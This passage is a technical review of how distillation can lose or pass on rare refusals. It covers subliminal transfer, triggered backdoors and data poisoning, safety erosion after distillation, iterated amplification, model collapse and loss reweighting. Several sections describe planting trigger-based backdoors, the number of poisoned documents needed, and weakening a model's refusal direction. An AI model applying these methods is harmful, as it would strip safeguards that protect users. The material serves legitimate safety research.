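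Benchmark knowledge passed more easily because benchmark training seems to change the teacher's outputs in many places, so even unrelated text carries some of the training's effects. A general readiness to refuse can pass the same way. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) weakened the refusal direction in two 7-billion-parameter teachers, then trained same-size students on up to 1,000 of their answers to harmless prompts. With the strongest weakening, the Qwen teacher gave unsafe answers to 92 per cent of harmful requests and its student to 60 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for a student of the unmodified teacher.

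The Llama student's rate of unsafe answers rose later. It answered only 5 per cent of harmful requests unsafely when its teacher's rate was 45 per cent, but 25 per cent when its teacher's rate reached 94. Even so, about 1,000 sampled answers passed on a general loss of caution, while Mansurov and colleagues' 3,000 passed on almost none of a refusal tied to one trigger. A student might therefore learn from harmless conversations how cautious its teacher is, without learning which unusual requests are dangerous.

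### Why probabilities carry traces that samples miss

Suppose a teacher refuses when a request combines three features, each common and harmless by itself. When one feature is present, the teacher's probability of starting with "Sorry" rises from 0.001 per cent to 0.1 per cent. If 300 training prompts contain that feature, there is a 74 per cent chance that none of the sampled replies starts with "Sorry". But the teacher's probabilities show the hundredfold rise on all 300 prompts. A student that did not learn this rise would have an excess loss of about 0.004 nats at the first token of each reply.

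A student that learned to multiply the odds of "Sorry" by 100 for each feature could then refuse the full combination without ever having seen it. Three features would turn odds of 1 to 100,000 into 10 to 1, or a 91 per cent chance of refusing. Real networks may not combine features this neatly, but this is one way a faint effect on ordinary prompts could become a strong one on rare prompts.

The same reasoning applies to subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's behaviour from text that has no visible connection to it. In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave a model a trait, such as a preference for cats, by adding a known vector to its activations. The model then wrote number sequences, and a copy of the original model had to learn the vector from them. The copy recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred sequences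 when it trained on full probabilities, but it still fell well short after tens of thousands when it trained on sampled tokens.

Their analysis splits the vector into separate directions. Let δ_i be the size of the trait along direction i, and let λ_i measure how strongly a change in that direction alters predictions on the training text. At the start of training, the signal along that direction is about

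λ_i δ_i, plus noise with a standard deviation of √(λ_i/N),

where N is the number of sampled tokens. Full probabilities remove the noise. To recover δ_i, the student has to undo the multiplication by λ_i, which it does gradually over many steps. Doing so also magnifies the noise, leaving an error of about 1/√(λ_i N). A direction that has 100 times less effect on the training text therefore needs 100 times as many sampled tokens for the same accuracy.

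With full probabilities, the student needs only more training. The fraction of δ_i that it has recovered after k steps is

1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^k,

where η is the learning rate. For example, if ηλ_i is 0.01, the student recovers 99 per cent in 500 steps. If it is 0.0001, the student recovers only 5 per cent in 500 steps, but 99 per cent in 50,000. If λ_i is zero, the training text contains nothing about that part of the trait, and neither method can recover it.

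A refusal for one rare danger probably depends on directions that hardly affect ordinary text. The replies that Mansurov and colleagues sampled may therefore have contained a trace of the triggered refusal that was too noisy for a student to use. However, a refusal that depends on a trigger is more complicated than the trait in Chen and colleagues' experiment, which was present in everything the teacher wrote and required the student to learn only a single vector.

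There is some evidence that far more samples would help. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. It also did so on 20.2 per cent of prompts with names the teacher hadn't trained on. This conditional behaviour passed to students in two set-ups. One used the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens on 90,000 sequences, and the other used sampled tokens from 4.5 million sequences. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that sampled outputs do not transmit the refusal at all in their set-up, but they used only 3,000 examples.

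A second task in *Beyond Owls* shows that a student can learn part of a behaviour from samples without learning the rest. The teacher learned to predict the four outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, then continued lists of ordinary words. A student trained on the sampled words learned the answer format, four whole numbers, but its predictions were useless. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same text also learned some of the calculation, and its predictions explained 38 per cent of the variation in the right answers, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher's.

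In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), broad unsafe habits passed to student agents, but a policy that depended on a trigger did not. The teacher had learned that policy only weakly, so the result is weak evidence about whether a teacher that had learned it better would have passed it on.

### The effect of trigger frequency

Training a student on the teacher's full probabilities helps much less when nothing in the training text resembles the trigger. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six Llama 2 teachers that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The teachers complied with 10 to 93 per cent of these requests, but no student trained on their probabilities complied with more than 6 per cent. The trigger words appeared in about 1 per cent or less of the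 training instructions.

Triggers made of common words passed to students much more often, with success rates of up to about 60 per cent. To test whether frequency was the reason, De Muri and colleagues removed every training example that contained any of the trigger words, then put these examples back in stages. The student inherited more of the behaviour as they put more examples back. They kept the teacher and the student's size the same, so the change came from the training text. Most of the effect came from examples that contained only one part of the trigger.

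Mansurov and colleagues found a similar pattern with refusals. When the same-size Qwen student trained on probabilities for ordinary replies, it refused 69 per cent of prompts with the common-word trigger, but only 10.5 to 17 per cent of those with a made-up word or an unusual number. For Gemma, the figures were 85.5 per cent and 41.5 to 46 per cent. Rare triggers transferred to students better in this study than in De Muri and colleagues' first test. One possible reason is that De Muri and colleagues' students had already learned to refuse harmful requests and had to unlearn this, whereas Mansurov and colleagues' students only had to refuse more often.

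A dangerous request is less arbitrary than a made-up word, because its subject, its tone and the kind of help it seeks may each appear in harmless requests. If the teacher's probabilities shift slightly in response to each of these, a student could inherit the refusal from ordinary text. A request that is dangerous because of one obscure compound is more like a rare trigger, since ordinary text seldom mentions the compound.

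### Whether the smaller students ran out of capacity

Among students trained on probabilities for ordinary replies, the smaller student refused less often than the one the same size as the teacher. This held for each of the four triggers in both model families, with gaps of 4 to 50 percentage points. A shortage of capacity would produce this pattern, but Mansurov and colleagues ran each experiment only once.

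But the smaller students also started from different weights than their teachers, whereas the same-size students started from their teachers' original weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that traits pass through unrelated text mainly when teacher and student share a starting model. The smaller students might therefore have inherited less even if they had been as large as their teachers.

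De Muri and colleagues' results suggest that a student can sometimes inherit a teacher's behaviour even when their starting weights differ. They distilled a Llama 2 teacher that answered in French when its trigger was present. A Llama 2 student did the same on 62.8 per cent of triggered prompts, and Mistral 7B, a student of about the same size from a different developer, did so on 68.6 per cent. Starting weights may matter less when the training text contains parts of the trigger, as it did here and for Mansurov and colleagues' common-word trigger, than when the text is unrelated to the behaviour.

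To isolate the effect of capacity, researchers would need students of several sizes, none of which shared its teacher's starting weights. They could also train the smallest student directly on the triggered refusal to check whether it can learn the refusal without getting worse at anything else.

### What a few hundred examples can do

Models as small as 600 million parameters can learn a rare conditional behaviour from direct examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In a few hundred documents scattered through the training text, a trigger phrase came just before gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough.

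A model with 600 million parameters therefore has enough capacity for at least one triggered behaviour. This makes it less likely that a lack of capacity explains why the 600-million-parameter Qwen student refused only 19 per cent of triggered prompts. The comparison is loose, because writing gibberish is simpler than refusing a request.

This result is compatible with Gu and colleagues' biography experiments, in which a model could see a biography 3,000 times without storing it. The model must store each biography's facts separately, whereas the 250 documents all teach the same behaviour, so their frequencies add up. Together they made up 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's training text, over 100 times the share that each biography needed in Gu and colleagues' 410-million-parameter model.

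The constant number of documents is also consistent with a threshold frequency that falls as models grow. Souly and colleagues trained larger models on proportionally more text, so the trigger was about 22 times rarer in the largest model's training data than in the smallest's. The threshold would fall about 35-fold over the same range of sizes if it followed the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured, so the largest model could still learn the behaviour from the same number of documents.

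Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of triggered examples, and increasing the harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. In each experiment, the examples consistently paired the trigger with one behaviour. Souly and colleagues do not establish whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

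A developer can easily write a few hundred examples of a one-in-a-million request, but would have to draw about 250 million prompts at random from everyday use to expect 250 of them. The teacher would also have to refuse consistently, since a mixture of refusals and answers would teach the student something less useful.

### Losing refusals the student already had

Student models often start as chat assistants that already refuse harmful requests. If such a student answers a dangerous request after distillation, it may have failed to inherit its teacher's refusal, or it may have lost its own. Testing the student on such requests before and after distillation shows whether it lost refusals it already had.

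In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three students on responses sampled from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1 per cent of the test prompts. After training, Gemma-2-2B's unsafe response rate rose from 5.0 to 21.6 per cent, and Qwen3-8B's rose from 5.7 to 8.3 per cent. Llama-3-8B's rose from 12.5 to 13.9 per cent, which was within the variation between training runs.

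Missing coverage can't explain the Gemma result, because the training data consisted of harmful prompts. Limited capacity is not a convincing explanation either, because the same network was safer before training, and because unsafe responses also rose in further tests of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model (by 8.4 percentage points) and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model (by 6.8 points).

The content of the teacher's responses was part of the cause. About a third were what Zhang and colleagues call boundary responses, such as careful discussions of a sensitive topic that avoided giving harmful help. When the researchers trained the students only on simple refusals, the unsafe response rate fell to 5.9 per cent in Llama and 4.0 per cent in Qwen, both below their original rates. In Gemma it was 12.0 per cent, still more than double the original rate. A small student may learn from the teacher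 to discuss dangerous subjects without learning how to keep the discussion safe.

Distillation on harmless tasks can also weaken refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models on everyday instructions, using both reference answers and a larger teacher's probabilities. One version of the training text used the chat format, with special markers separating the user's turn from the assistant's. The other was plain text. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests on the test where the chat format weakened refusals most.

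| Student and test | Before distillation | After, chat format | After, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% |

The losses were much smaller on AdvBench, a test of openly harmful instructions, where compliance never rose by more than 6 percentage points. A developer who ran only that test would have missed most of the losses.

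In knapsack terms, refusals have no value of their own in a training set without harmful requests, so training can overwrite them even if the student has spare capacity. Training on plain text reduced this damage, perhaps because it left the student's behaviour in the chat format mostly unchanged, but it also improved the students' scores on ordinary instructions less. After training in the chat format, the students' activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly, which is closer to blurring the distinction than to dropping it.

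Further training can weaken a model's refusals even without a teacher. When Budathoki and colleagues trained Gemma on the reference answers alone, in the chat format, it complied with 53.2 per cent of the SORRY-Bench requests, slightly more than after distillation. For Llama on HarmBench, training without the teacher raised compliance to only 22.5 per cent, so in that case the teacher's probabilities seem to have weakened refusals further.

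A student can become less safe than both its teacher and the student itself before training. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a Llama model trained on the answers of a medical model. On 50 harmful medical prompts, the teacher gave 33 unsafe answers, while the Llama model gave 23 before training and 43 afterwards. A failure to inherit the teacher's behavior would not explain this increase.

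Some losses can be repaired without making the student larger, as with recovery training after pruning. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) suggest that students lose truthfulness and ethical judgement because the training text seldom covers them and because limited capacity favours the most common patterns. They adjusted small GPT-2 students using pairs of better and worse answers, while keeping their other predictions close to the original. The students' preference for the better answers improved modestly, by 5 to 9 per cent on ethics and 2 to 5 per cent on truthfulness, and perplexity rose by at most 1.6 per cent. The students could therefore hold somewhat more of the desired behaviour with almost no loss of ordinary performance.

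### Reporting what distillation loses

Reporting only a student's main score leaves out most of these losses. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) objects to what he calls the retention assumption, that a student with its teacher's score has kept the abilities that made the teacher reliable. Wang describes distillation as a lossy projection. Two buildings with different backs could look the same in a photograph taken from the front. Similarly, training makes the student match the teacher on the outputs and prompts that the developer chose, and leaves its other behaviour partly or wholly unconstrained.

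Wang measures the loss of an ability c by

Δ_c = the average of d_c(teacher's behaviour on x, student's behaviour on x) over inputs x from D_c,

where d_c measures how far apart the two behaviours are and D_c is a set of inputs on which the ability matters. For a rare refusal, D_c would contain only dangerous requests. Its frequency in everyday use then drops out of the calculation. The student's excess loss on those requests counts in full, however little it adds to the average over everyday inputs.

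He proposes that developers publish a Distillation Loss Statement with each student. In it, the developer would name the intended use, the main score, the other abilities that matter for that use, and the inputs that test them. The developer would also list the losses found, say which ones are acceptable, and explain what they mean for deployment. For Budathoki and colleagues' Gemma student, the statement would include both the rise in its average score on ordinary instructions from 22.4 to 30.2 and the rise in its compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench from 16 to 51 per cent.

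Some differences from the teacher are welcome. Mansurov and colleagues planted their triggered refusal as a defect, so a developer would be glad if a student didn't inherit it. Wang accepts that students need not keep every behaviour and that many abilities are hard to measure, especially when developers can see only the teacher's answers. Developers also can't include a rare danger in D_c unless they have thought of it.

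## Whether losses build up over repeated rounds of distillation

A developer who distils a model once can compare the student with its teacher and restore what is missing. In iterated amplification, however, copies of the student help train its successor, so if the student has lost a refusal, later models may lack it too.

Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, lists conditions that the scheme probably has to meet. One is that distillation produces a faster model without "losing important aspects of what H values", where H is the human overseer. The same human takes part in every round and may be able to supply something the copies have lost.

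### A simple model of retention

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose the first teacher has many rare behaviours, and the current student still has a share x of them. During amplification, the team recovers each missing behaviour with probability g. During distillation, each behaviour that the team has reaches the new student with probability s. The new student's share is then

x′ = s(x + (1 − x)g).

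If the team never recovers anything, g is 0 and the share after n rounds is sⁿ. With s = 0.9, 35 per cent remains after ten rounds. If g is above 0, the share settles at sg/(1 − s + sg), where each round restores as many behaviours as it loses. With s = 0.9 and g = 0.5, that is about 82 per cent.

| Survival (s) | Recovery (g) | Share after 10 rounds | Share in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 35% | 0% |
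| 0.9 | 0.01 | 37% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 54% | 47% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 82% | 82% |
| 0.99 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 91% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 94% | 91% |

Better distillation delays the loss, but without any recovery the share still falls to zero.

In the model, every behaviour has the same risk of being lost in every round, but a shortage of capacity might affect the same behaviours each time. If students always lack room for the same tenth of the behaviours, the first student loses that tenth and later ones keep the rest, so the share kept stays at 90 per cent even without recovery. The team might work out the missing behaviours again, but the next student would drop them again. Losses would then grow only if later students had less room for rare behaviours. This could well happen in iterated amplification, because each team is meant to teach its student new skills, which compete for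 the same capacity.

### Recovering a lost behaviour

To recover a refusal, the team needs a reason to examine the request and must then work out the right response. If it examines one in ten dangerous requests and judges nine in ten of those correctly, g is 0.09.

Cotra compares the scheme to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go. Its network suggests moves, a search explores where they lead, and the network learns to predict the moves that the search selects. If the network stopped suggesting an unusual winning move, the search could find it again, and the result of the game would confirm that it wins. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who criticizes the scheme, argues that this outside check keeps AlphaGo Zero on target. A network that could check its moves only against its own evaluations might stop improving. Refusals have no equivalent of winning a game, so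 the human has to judge whether they are right.

Some refusals would be fairly easy to recover. If someone asks how to grow a dangerous pathogen, one copy can consider what the organism does to people and another can consider who might want it. Together they may then refuse, even if a single copy would have answered. But if every copy has lost the fact that an obscure compound is used to make a weapon, discussion won't recover it. The human would have to know it or look it up.

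Dividing up the work can also hide a danger, because a copy that sees only one harmless-looking step has no reason to question the whole request. Yudkowsky objects more generally that the good intentions of a group's members can't guide the group if no member understands what the group is doing. Christiano replies that he doesn't assume a system of well-meaning parts will be well-meaning. He wants to start with weak agents that aren't pursuing harmful goals and combine them in ways that don't introduce any. His reply addresses harmful goals better than it addresses dangers that nobody notices.

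Even if the team recovers a refusal, the new student will probably not learn it unless the training prompts include a similar request.

### Reliability amplification

A team of copies can be less reliable than a single copy. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going badly wrong, a team relies on ten copies, and one failure spoils the team's answer. If each student fails as often as its team, the failure rate rises about tenfold per round at first, reaching about 10 per cent after five rounds and 63 per cent after six.

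Christiano proposes reliability amplification as a remedy, which combines several copies into a group that fails less often than one copy. Three copies discuss a decision, and each proposes an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. If sound copies always recognise good proposals, the group fails only when at least two of the three copies fail. A failure rate of 1 per cent would fall to 0.03 per cent. Even if teamwork then raised that rate tenfold, to 0.3 per cent, reliability would still improve from round to round.

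That is the best case. Christiano thinks copies would more likely recognise good proposals imperfectly, which might reduce failures only by a constant factor. That factor would have to outweigh the increase in failures from teamwork. The discussion also leaves each copy less time for the task itself.

A lost refusal is harder to correct this way because the copies all have the same weights, so if one misses a danger, the others will probably miss it too. If each copy wrongly answers a particular request 90 per cent of the time, and their errors on that request are otherwise independent, at least two of three will answer it 97 per cent of the time. Voting would therefore lower the chance of a refusal from 10 per cent to 3 per cent. Letting any copy veto an answer would raise it to 27 per cent, but would also block more harmless requests. Christiano treats failures on particular inputs as a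 separate problem, which he calls security amplification.

### Imperfect copies of imperfect copies

Yudkowsky accepts that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as that person. But he thinks exact imitation would take an extremely powerful AI, so he asks how fast the guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact. The question matters more when distillation is repeated, because each later model imperfectly imitates a team made up largely of imperfect imitations. He would want evidence that good values survive both the first imitation and the later ones.

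The type of error matters as well as its size. Yudkowsky thinks a copy of a trustworthy person might be fairly safe if it differed only in being slightly less intelligent. But if the copy is only known to be indistinguishable from the person to a human judge, it could differ in any way the judge can't detect. The judge could easily miss that the copy fails to refuse a one-in-a-million request that the person would refuse, since the judge would be unlikely to try that request.

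Christiano agrees that exact imitation isn't plausible, but says his approach doesn't depend on it. He expects imperfect copies to make many mistakes, and hopes to arrange training so that even a much less capable copy doesn't pursue harmful goals. He would rely on better oversight and on methods for improving worst-case behaviour, and considers both hard problems. The disagreement is partly about whether errors will stay benign, in Christiano's sense. Losing a rare refusal can also be benign in this sense, so he would still need amplification to recover it.

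### How rare cases vanish from generated data

Research on model collapse provides evidence about repeated training without amplification. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied chains of models in which each learns from its predecessor's output. They found that improbable cases disappear first. If each model generates a million examples, a one-in-a-million case has about a 37 per cent chance of being absent from the next model's training data, and a model that only copies frequencies can't bring it back.

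In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on its predecessor's continuations of the original passages. Later models produced more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability, along with some that it would never have produced. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about church architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

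How long a rare case lasts depends on how many examples of it there were at the start. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, analysed models that simply estimate frequencies from their predecessor's samples. In one version, a case with λ original examples survives k rounds with probability

1 − exp(−λa_k), where a₁ = 1 and a_{k+1} = 1 − exp(−a_k).

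| Original examples | Chance of surviving 10 rounds | Chance of surviving 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 86% |

This formula gives a refusal with 250 examples an even chance of surviving about 700 rounds. It accounts only for losses from random sampling, so a real student could lose the refusal much sooner for other reasons.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) add in *A Tale of Tails* that developers often cut off the tail deliberately by having models ignore unlikely tokens when they generate text. In the paper's simplest theory, the error from missing rare cases grows in proportion to the number of rounds. In an experiment, a transformer that computes greatest common divisors learned new divisors in bursts, like separate skills, but a successor trained only on generated data failed to learn some of them.

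In both accounts, limited capacity behaves differently from sampling, which supports the earlier point that a fixed shortage of capacity need not cause a new loss every round. Shumailov and colleagues note that if a model's limited ability to represent the data were the only source of error, it could cause a loss only in the first generation. In Dohmatob and colleagues' formula for a memory of limited width, the number of rounds multiplies the error from missing rare cases but not the error from limited width.

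### When original data prevents collapse

Keeping some original data helps considerably. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when they kept a random 10 per cent of the original text in each round. Dohmatob and colleagues greatly reduced the damage to a Llama 2 model by mixing in 2 per cent.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that the test loss of small language models rose from round to round when each round's generated text replaced the previous data. When they added the new text to all the earlier data, the loss stayed level or fell. They also proved, for a simple linear model, that the error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulate.

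However, these results concern average loss. In the same study, models that generated faces from accumulated data still reproduced major differences such as gender, but no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, therefore separate average loss from loss on rare cases. They consider a catastrophic rise in average loss unlikely under realistic conditions, but expect models to lose some of the rare cases. It is unclear how much they will lose or how quickly.

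Theorists also disagree about when original data are enough to prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent it even as the share of real data approaches zero, if certain standard assumptions hold. Without those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a contrary result that collapse persists despite mixing real and synthetic data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data.

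For iterated amplification, the equivalent would be to keep the first overseer's refusals in every later training set. This wouldn't be enough if later answers contradicted them. Suppose the first student stops refusing a request, and it and its successors add nine harmful answers to that request to the training data. The original refusal would then be one answer in ten, and a student trained to match the data would refuse about 10 per cent of the time. The developer would have to remove the harmful answers or give the refusal more weight.

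The comparison with model collapse fits best when g is zero, because a chain of models that only copy each other has no team or human to work out what is missing. It fits less well when a developer takes the prompts from elsewhere, since in model collapse the models generate all the data, including the situations in it. With outside prompts, dangerous requests needn't become rarer from one round of distillation to the next, even if the students stop refusing them.

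### Experiments over several rounds

Some recent experiments include a step that resembles amplification. In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that carry out household and crafting tasks in simulated environments. The teacher is the current model, given a summary of lessons from its own completed attempt. The student, which doesn't see the summary, learns to act as the teacher would and then becomes the next teacher.

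With an existing method called OEL, performance was worse after three cycles than after one in all six settings tested. An 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 57 per cent of unfamiliar household tasks before training, 67 per cent after one cycle and 41 per cent after three. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, success also declined when the model received the same summaries each time. In the simple model, g may therefore fall as well as x, because the team is made up of the models that are getting worse.

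Jin and colleagues added a penalty for changing how the student responds when it does have the summary. With this penalty alone, the smaller model's final success rate on unfamiliar tasks was 54 per cent, compared with 39 per cent without it. The study measured average success, so it doesn't show what happened to rare behaviours.

Repeated self-distillation can also gradually weaken a model's refusals. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained models on their own replies to 20 harmful prompts, all of which the models had initially handled safely. The teacher was the same model with a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" added to the prompt. At each model's most harmful point, compliance with a separate set of harmful requests had risen from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 14B and from 31 to 97 per cent for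 Qwen3 14B. The phrase didn't make the original models more compliant, so the change built up through repeated training.

This is the kind of compounding Yudkowsky feared, but limited capacity is an unlikely cause. The models stayed the same size and still did well on mathematics and instruction-following, and the problem was worse in larger models. Each round was only one training step on one reply, much less than a full distillation. Among harmless prompts, only specially selected ones had this effect.

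A limited search found no experiment that tracked a rare behaviour through several rounds of amplification and distillation. In their first experiments, Christiano and Amodei amplified an algorithmic training signal and left human judgement for later work.

Researchers could measure s and g by planting refusals of varying rarity in the first teacher. They would test each student alone, then test whether a team of its copies recovered the refusals the student had lost. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds would help show whether students lose different refusals by chance or the same ones each time, as expected from a fixed shortage of capacity.

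## Giving rare, high-stakes inputs more weight in training

Ordinary training does not account for harm, but a developer can correct for this by weighting dangerous requests more heavily in the loss, showing them more often, or training the model to do well on the group of inputs it handles worst instead of on average. These methods can work, particularly when a model is too small to fit everything, but they need examples of dangerous requests, and some are very hard to find.

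### Weighting and oversampling

To weight examples, the developer multiplies the loss on each input x by a number w(x), so that training minimises

Σ_x p(x) w(x) ℓ(x).

To oversample, the developer leaves the loss alone and draws inputs from a new distribution q(x), which is proportional to p(x)w(x). Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, give the identity that connects the two:

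Σ_x p(x) × (q(x)/p(x)) × ℓ(x) = Σ_x q(x) ℓ(x).

The same holds for the gradient, so both methods push the parameters in the same direction on average, but weighting is much noisier when the input is rare.

Suppose a dangerous request occurs once in a million inputs, and the developer wants it to carry about 1 per cent of the total weight. The developer can either give it a weight of 10,000 or make it appear 10,000 times as often. With batches of 4,096 inputs, the two methods compare as follows.

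| | Weight of 10,000 | 10,000 times as many appearances |
|---|---|---|
| Batches that contain the request | 1 in 244 | practically all |
| Typical number of copies in such a batch | 1 | 41 |
| Weight of the request in such a batch (all other inputs = 1) | 2.4 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation of that weight over all batches | 0.16 | 0.0016 |

With weighting, the model trains on about 243 batches that don't contain the request, then on one in which a single example outweighs the other 4,095 together. Oversampling instead produces a small, steady update at every step. The standard deviation is √w times as large under weighting, which is 100 times here. To make weighting as smooth as oversampling, the developer would need batches of about 41 million inputs.

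Adam can cancel much of the extra loss weight on a rare input because it divides updates by the recent size of the gradients. If only a rare, dangerous request uses a parameter, a loss weight of 10,000 multiplies both the gradient and the divisor by 10,000, so the update hardly changes. Oversampling gives the parameter more updates, which usually makes it the better choice for very rare inputs if the developer has enough different examples. Restating inputs compactly, as Gu and colleagues did with facts, also raises their frequency.

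### The worst group and the worst fraction

With either method, the developer has to choose the weights in advance. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let training choose them. The developer divides the data into groups, and training minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

max_g (average loss on group g).

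Each group has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At each step, the algorithm

1. computes the loss on an example from one group,
2. multiplies that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and
3. updates the model with the example's gradient multiplied by the group's new weight.

Weight therefore moves towards the groups where the model's loss is highest. A group's frequency doesn't appear in the objective, so a one-in-a-million request counts as much as a common one if it has its own group. But if one group consists of something unpredictable, such as random telephone numbers, its loss will stay the highest and the other groups will get little weight.

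Fixed weights can't always reproduce the result of minimising the worst-case loss. Sagawa and colleagues describe a case with two examples in which minimising any weighted average of the losses gives a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of them. Minimising the worst-case loss instead gives a compromise model with a loss of at most 0.6 on both.

A developer who can't define groups can minimise the average loss over the worst fraction α of inputs, known as the conditional value at risk. This equals the smallest value over β of

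β + (1/α) × average of max(0, ℓ(x) − β).

At the best β, only inputs with a loss above β affect training. If α is 1 per cent, each of them has a weight of 100. This exceeds the 25 that the refusal needed in the earlier worked example, but about 10,000 other inputs in every million get the same weight, so competition for capacity also increases. The method selects inputs by loss rather than harm, so misspelt surnames could make up much of the 1 per cent with the highest loss.

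### Why weights fade in large networks

Weights matter only if the model has to do worse on some inputs to do better on others. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs in photographs, with weights ranging from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs, but the effect had disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. Networks with different weights agreed on 82 per cent of the test images on average, compared with 78 per cent for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

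The effect of the weights faded because the networks could fit every training image. Once a network labels an image correctly, the loss on that image is roughly e^(−m), where m is the margin, or the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. A weight of 256 changes this to 256e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 5.5)), which is the same as making the margin 5.5 smaller. Training keeps increasing the margins, so a difference of 5.5 matters less and less. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of this process.

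Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters restored some of the effect of loss weighting, presumably by keeping the margins small. Stopping training early also preserves the effect. When they fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases, the effect of the most extreme loss weights took more than 100 passes through the data to fade, while developers usually stop after three or four. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) analyses this early phase of training.

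The effect of repeating examples should fade in the same way, because the final boundary between the classes depends on where the examples lie, not on how many copies there are. Removing some examples of one class did have a lasting effect, so adding new and different examples probably would too.

Sagawa and colleagues tested networks that couldn't fit every training photograph because a strong penalty discouraged large parameters. One task was to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs showed a waterbird on land. Another was to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs showed a blond man. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, meaning the one the network classified least accurately.

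| Dataset and penalty | Training on average loss | Training on worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Birds, strong | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour, standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Hair colour, strong | 37.8% | 86.7% |

Under the strong penalty, the network trained on average loss correctly classified only 36 per cent of the worst group of birds, even in its training photographs. The network trained on worst-group loss correctly classified 98 per cent. This is close to an example of the capacity argument, since accuracy on the rare group was poor when the network was trained on average loss and high when the objective changed. However, the limit came from a penalty on the parameters rather than a smaller network.

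Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different widths on the hair-colour data, weighting each group in inverse proportion to its frequency. The narrowest network had an error rate of 25.6 per cent on its worst group. Networks wide enough to fit every training example had error rates above 60 per cent on theirs, even though their average error was lower. Without the weights, networks of every width did badly on the worst group.

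The wide networks seem to have memorised the rare training examples and relied on gender for the rest. A wide student might likewise memorise the dangerous requests it has seen without learning what they have in common. In these experiments, discarding most of the common examples worked better for large networks than giving the rare ones more weight.

Weighting should help most when the student's capacity is scarce, because a student that could match its teacher's output probabilities on every input would minimise the loss whatever the weights were.

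### Tests on language models

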